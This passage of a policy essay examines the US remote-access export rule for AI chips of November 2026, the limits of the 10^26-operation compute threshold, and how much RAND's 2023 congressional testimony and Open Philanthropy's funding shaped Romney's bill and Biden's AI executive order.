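Nvidia's argument against remote shutdown is strong, because hospitals and banks use these chips and anyone who stole the master key could turn them all off. Its argument against location checks is much weaker, because they give nobody control over the chip. By December 2025, Nvidia itself had built optional software for customers that could show where its chips were. That made it hard to argue that location checks were impractical, although smugglers won't install optional software.

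Even a perfect on-chip control would take years to have much effect, because the millions of chips already in use would lack it. A location check also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia, where the chips would pass the check.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Renting chips was legal for a long time because of how BIS defined an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network. A Chinese company that needed a license to buy chips for its own data center in Malaysia could therefore use the same chips in someone else's data center without one.

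The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS express power over this kind of access. The House passed a version in September 2024 and another in January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22, and sent it to the Senate.

The administration then acted under the existing powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on November 16 and in force three days later, controls exports of the chips rather than remote access to them. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to an overseas data center that supplies "significant volumes" of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

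The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in an online store. BIS considers them less of a threat. These systems run on the same kind of chips as language models, so a data center will have to know what its customers are doing as well as who they are.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. The chips in the worked example have a TPP of 16,000 each, so 750 of them would reach it. At 40 percent use, those 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, so the rule's threshold looks very low by comparison.

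The threshold looks more sensible when compared with an actual Chinese model. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text). A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The 750 chips could do that in about four months. A threshold of 10,000 chips would have let DeepSeek rent all the chips it needed.

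Biden's order counted only the machines in a single data center, so operators could avoid it by splitting work among several. The rule also requires an operator to add up the computing power of data centers that share work over a network. An operator must get a license if it first uses its chips for permitted customers and later switches to Chinese customers above the threshold. Export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a little American technology, but an exporter who knows of a prohibited use can't rely on that exemption under this rule.

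Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions." Morrison Foerster also notes that BIS makes "significant but contestable" claims about whether such services were legal before the rule. Those claims are hard to reconcile with BIS's own opinions of 2009 and 2014, and a data center that relied on those opinions could reasonably object if BIS punished it for past contracts.

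A separate part of the rule requires a license for any advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The exemption is easier to administer than checking every sale, but it gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones that may be just as careful.

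The rule formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. BIS can now restrict a Chinese company's use of American chips in Malaysia, but it has given up the control that would have applied to an American company exporting the weights of its best closed model.

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. BIS will still have to enforce the rule, with a staff that Gregory Allen thought much too small in 2023. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS issued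 the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

By late 2026, a know-your-customer duty of the kind RAND's witnesses had wanted was in force, but it applied mostly abroad. The new rule covers exports and transfers in foreign countries. It does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, and it never included the 2024 proposal to make the cloud company identify that customer.

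### Whether 10^26 still picks out dangerous models

The threshold Alstott suggested, 10^26 operations, was several times more than any earlier training run had used, so for a while it covered only models whose abilities nobody had yet seen. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 was one of the first models to pass it, in February 2025. Trump had revoked the reporting requirement a month earlier.

The computing threshold was already a poor guide to a model's ability by then. On the day of the revocation, DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. Training V3 had taken about a thirtieth of the threshold, and the further training for R1 added far too little to reach it.

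Better methods explain much of this. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in March 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. If that rate held, the requirement would have fallen about 27-fold in the 38 months to December 2026, and a developer could now do with 4 × 10^24 operations what took 10^26 when Biden issued his order. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives a reduction of between about 190-fold and 7-fold.

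Training compute also doesn't fully measure a model's capability. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model's total won't include the compute used to train the large one. Users can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If officials want early notice of models with unknown abilities, it should rise as the largest training runs grow, as Alstott's description of "several times larger" implies. If they want to catch every model that could help someone make a known weapon, it should fall as methods improve, because a dangerous model remains dangerous after newer models surpass it. A fixed threshold gradually fails at both purposes because it covers more and more ordinary commercial models while missing efficient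 ones that can do as much harm.

Biden's order partly addressed this problem by requiring the Commerce Department to update its thresholds regularly. California has given a state agency a similar task starting in 2027, but the agency can only recommend changes to the legislature. Trump's 2026 order on frontier AI avoids the problem by defining covered models by their cyber abilities, but it loses the advance notice that was the best reason for counting chips and operations.

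Compute is still useful for deciding which companies to ask for information, and the right threshold depends on what companies above it must do. A low threshold for licensing would hold back many harmless models, but reporting would be a small burden. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A small office could have read reports on all of them, even if it had the staff to test only a few.

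## How far the witnesses' advice caused what followed

Jason Matheny of RAND suggested a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations to a House committee in June 2023. His colleague Jeff Alstott repeated the figure in September, President Biden's executive order used it in October, and Senator Romney and three colleagues included it in their framework in April 2024. The matching figures don't establish that RAND gave the number to the White House and then to the Senate, though that may be roughly what happened. The letter setting out the framework (U.S. Senate, 2024) cites the executive order, not the testimony, as its source for the threshold.

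### Why a match proves little

Many people were proposing similar rules in 2023, so a Senate aide could have put together most of RAND's program from other sources. Microsoft asked in May for developers to tell the government about large training runs, and in July Dario Amodei asked for tests during training and protection against theft.

Shared wording is also unreliable evidence of influence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes Senator Cory Booker saying in May 2023 that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, and William Dally of Nvidia using the same image that September. Alstott used it a week after Dally, but Dally meant that controls were futile, while Alstott meant that officials had to act before a model's release. The image is a cliché, so none of them needed to get it from the others.

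Committee staff choose the witnesses and can pick someone who will support a plan the staff already like. In that case, the testimony resembles the later bill because both reflect what the staff wanted.

Congressional staff may instead have got the plan privately from Alstott, months before he testified. Politico reported in October 2023, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Alstott had emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of a network of policy groups on April 19. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He also said it was not a RAND report and asked them not to post it publicly online. A RAND spokesman said the request was made because the proposal was not final. Also on April 19, Matheny told Senator Joe Manchin that the country needed a licensing regime. By the time Alstott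 testified in September, some staff members had known his ideas for about five months, so the hearing record may leave out his most effective advice.

Evidence about what people did is more useful. Knowing that a bill's sponsor heard the testimony helps, and knowing that the sponsor cited it helps more. Proof that a witness helped write the text is better still, though officials might have chosen the same rule without that help. The table applies these tests to the two cases with the most evidence.

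| Evidence | What else could explain it | Romney's bill, 2024 | Biden's order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording or design | The idea was common, or both came from a third source | Yes | Yes |
| A sponsor heard the testimony | The sponsor already agreed | Two of five sponsors | Does not apply |
| The sponsors cited the testimony | They wanted support for a decision they had already made | Yes, for the danger and the lack of authority | No |
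| The witness's institution helped with drafting | Officials would have written much the same text | No public evidence | Yes, though accounts differ on how much |

### The bill from Romney and Hassan

Senator Hassan chaired the September 19 hearing, and Romney was the senior Republican. Fifteen months later, both were among the five sponsors of the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (U.S. Senate, 2024). The other three sponsors, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, had not been at the hearing. None of the three other senators who attended (Jacky Rosen, James Lankford and Rick Scott) was an original sponsor.

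Romney was worried before the witnesses spoke. According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, he said in his opening remarks that he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful. He then listed ideas he had already heard: an international agreement, a new agency, expert testing before release, and tracking of powerful chips. The framework he published seven months later contains some version of all four. After the testimony, he said it had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul," which suggests that the witnesses confirmed a fear he already had, though Politico took the remark as a sign that Alstott's message had affected him.

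This doesn't rule out an earlier influence. Romney said senators had been getting briefings from "various luminaries in the technology community," and some of those people may have known RAND's work. His staff may also have been among the 40 who saw Alstott's proposal.

The framework letter cites testimony from the hearing for the points that advanced AI could contribute to extreme national security risks and that the government may lack the authority to respond. A footnote names Alstott. The second point is the testimony's most likely contribution to the letter. Alstott made it when Romney asked him who should be in charge, and both he and the letter applied it to "broadly capable" AI.

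The U.S. Senate letter has 28 footnotes, and Alstott's testimony is one of its many sources. The letter gives more space to Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, quoting his testimony from the energy hearing where Anna Puglisi also appeared. It does not credit any witness with the licensing plan. Senator Reed's office described oversight of "hardware, development, and deployment" in its announcement, which is close to Alstott's "hardware, training, and release." But every frontier model goes through those stages, so two people could easily divide the problem the same way.

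The letter also cites RAND's biological experiment as evidence of danger. Its footnote cites a 2023 report, although RAND had published results in January 2024, more than two months before the senators sent the letter. Those results showed no sign that the models had helped. The senators did acknowledge that much of the information was already online, as Dewey Murdick had pointed out at the hearing. Still, the outdated footnote suggests that they were collecting support for a concern they already had, and not following RAND's evidence closely.

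Other people advised the sponsors before they wrote the bill. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted the framework to cover the loss of control over AI systems as well as deliberate misuse. The bill still focused on weapons and cyberattacks, so the advice was not enough to change the senators' minds.

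*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, a release from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, includes statements from all five of the bill's sponsors, none of whom named a witness. Moran credited feedback from "across the tech industry, government and other stakeholders." According to the release, new models would also get a "presumption of approval." A company is more likely to have asked for that than Alstott, because under his comparison with rocket launches the developer would have had to show that its model was safe.

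The hearing probably gave the bill's sponsors an argument that authority was missing and some expert support for acting. There is little evidence that it determined the bill's design.

### RAND and the executive order

RAND's part in the executive order is better documented. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described it in a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). The letter relies mainly on a December 2023 Politico story, which reported that a senior information scientist at RAND (Alstott's title) and some of his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. They had worked particularly on Section 4, which contains the reporting requirement. According to Cruz, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later said that RAND had provided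 initial recommendations for some provisions.

Both accounts can be true, since a long draft sent early in the process is also an initial recommendation. Neither shows how much of RAND's text survived, and only a comparison of the successive drafts could show that.

This evidence concerns RAND's staff rather than their testimony. Biden signed the order 41 days after Alstott testified, but the White House had already announced in July that it was working on one. The testimony and the order probably resemble each other because some of the same people worked on both, and the order might have been the same if Alstott had never testified.

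Cruz exaggerated when he wrote that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The order covered reports on computing clusters and DNA screening, but not security standards for developers or independent assessments that could hold back a model. Either RAND left these out of its drafts or the White House removed them. A president can't easily create a licensing power without Congress, so RAND's staff had a good reason to ask less of the White House than of the Senate.

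RAND most likely influenced details of the order, such as the 10^26 threshold. It may also have influenced the use of the Defense Production Act, which Matheny had proposed in April, but government lawyers might have thought of the act without him, because few existing laws let a president demand information from companies. RAND is less likely to have been the reason the order existed, because Biden's staff had already obtained voluntary promises on testing from seven companies in July.

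The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists the records Cruz requested, including those of all RAND's meetings with federal employees from June 1 to November 1, 2023, and all the documents and research RAND had given the government since January 2021. These would be much better evidence of the testimony's influence than his comparison of the testimony with the finished order. He later questioned another nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, about its support for the order and its federal grants, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

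### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's money

Cruz also questioned RAND's motives. He argued that the order would protect established AI companies and that RAND had close ties to them, partly through Open Philanthropy, which he called their "charitable arm."

Several of Cruz's examples were weak. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, not from AI companies, and it had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Cruz wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left it in December 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict with RAND's policy work. Cruz also mentioned Tasha McCauley, who worked part time for RAND and had been on OpenAI's board. She is unlikely to have been acting for OpenAI, since she was one of the directors who had voted to fire Sam Altman.

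Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, was on Anthropic's board in 2023. He recommended the first gift to RAND listed below. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

| Date | Gift to RAND | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training in technology policy and a research fund |
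| May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, research and a new center on China |

Matheny could decide how to spend each gift. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by his earlier work on technology and security. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the October gift, and *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, describes the latest one. Open Philanthropy classed the $6 million for the policy center, which Alstott directed, under potential risks from advanced AI.

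Two AI researchers told Politico that this money was distorting the debate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had testified beside Matheny in March 2023, feared that Congress would turn to AI only once and would then focus on "speculative science fiction." Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, said licensing would strengthen the few companies able to comply with it. Politico described Open Philanthropy as closely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and has made catastrophic AI risk one of its priorities.

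Open Philanthropy also had a route into Congress that left less of a public record than testimony. It had given nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in government. By October 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal each had a Horizon fellow, and Blumenthal's had come directly from OpenAI. Horizon said it did not select people for their views on long-term risk. In a 2022 document, however, Open Philanthropy had said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and would also value "ideological diversity."

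These senators' later actions don't fit a simple account of donor control. Blumenthal proposed licensing, but Heinrich, Rounds and Young joined Chuck Schumer in writing the 2024 roadmap, which did not recommend licensing.

The think tanks' positions also don't fit the idea that funders' interests shaped the advice. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and depended on it much more than RAND did. Yet CSET's director, Murdick, told senators that AI added little to the biological threat. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said publicly in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners," two months after Alstott had circulated his licensing plan. If RAND was working for Anthropic's benefit, it was pushing a policy that one of the company's founders didn't want.

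The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee made a more careful criticism. On December 14, 2023, its leaders from both parties wrote to NIST about how the new AI Safety Institute would choose outside research partners. The signers included Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, who had heard Matheny testify in June. The leaders complained that AI safety researchers too often relied on one another's work and had not revised it enough in response to outside experts. Politico reported that NIST planned to work with RAND, though the letter didn't name it. The committee's concerns were the quality of the research and fair competition for federal money, and both could apply to a group with no private donors.

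RAND's spokesman said its "strict guidelines" kept funders from influencing its findings, and that RAND had reviewed Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust for conflicts of interest. RAND's reports also include a note on who paid for the work. When the money is an unrestricted gift, RAND may thank donors there only in general terms, so a reader might not learn that Open Philanthropy was one of them.

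The biological experiment is better evidence of RAND's independence than the guidelines are. RAND published the results the month after the House letter, although they did not support what Alstott had told the Senate. RAND had reason to want to look independent by then, but the experiment was already under way when Alstott testified, before either of Politico's stories. A donor who worries about bioweapons may also want to know how serious the danger is.

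Open Philanthropy's money may have affected which subjects RAND studied, even though RAND published an unwelcome result. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) points out that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny had worked on these dangers long before the 2023 gifts, so Open Philanthropy probably did not have to change his mind. Its money let him and others hire more people to work on catastrophic risk, and a committee looking for witnesses would then have found more experts on that subject than on faulty welfare software.

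The Washington Examiner also obtained government records showing that people from these institutes shaped policy from inside the government before the 2023 hearings. While Matheny was at the White House in 2021 and 2022, he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, who became one of the main designers of the controls on chip exports to China that Matheny praised to senators in April 2023. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it each month, so the donor did not pay for his work there. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

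The argument has continued since the order ended and since Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism for promoting AI "doom." Critics of the administration told Forlini that the attacks were a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

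### Research on who testified

Systematic research on AI witnesses is scarce. Leach studied the six AI oversight hearings that Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She found that the technology industry dominated. She counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants, which doesn't match her total of 21. She also classes Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly industry, although both asked for strict rules.

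Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's view of AI as hugely beneficial, impossible to stop and important to American values. They also tended to drop the companies' caveats. Altman told the subcommittee in May that AI might one day help cure cancer but couldn't yet. In July, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses."

Leach shows that senators and companies talked alike, but not which group started it. Booker, for example, used the genie metaphor four months before Dally did. Leach also writes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But he and Josh Hawley proposed licensing that September, over objections from some industry witnesses, so he wanted to control the companies even though he shared their optimism.

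She lists only one think-tank witness for Blumenthal's six hearings, Helen Toner of CSET, who appeared at the last one. Hassan and Romney heard only from think tanks at Hassan's hearing on September 19. Both groups of senators later proposed licensing for frontier models, and Blumenthal and Hawley published their outline before Alstott testified. Judging by this rough comparison, senators could arrive at the idea of licensing without hearing from a think tank in public, although Alstott's private proposal may also have reached Blumenthal's office.

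*CoCoHD* (2024) collects 32,697 hearing transcripts from 86 congressional committees, covering 1997 to 2024, and would make a larger study possible. Researchers could search later bills for unusual phrases that first appeared in testimony, and check whether those bills came more often from senators who had attended the hearing. They would still miss the closed forums and proposals sent by email, such as the one Alstott circulated in April 2023.
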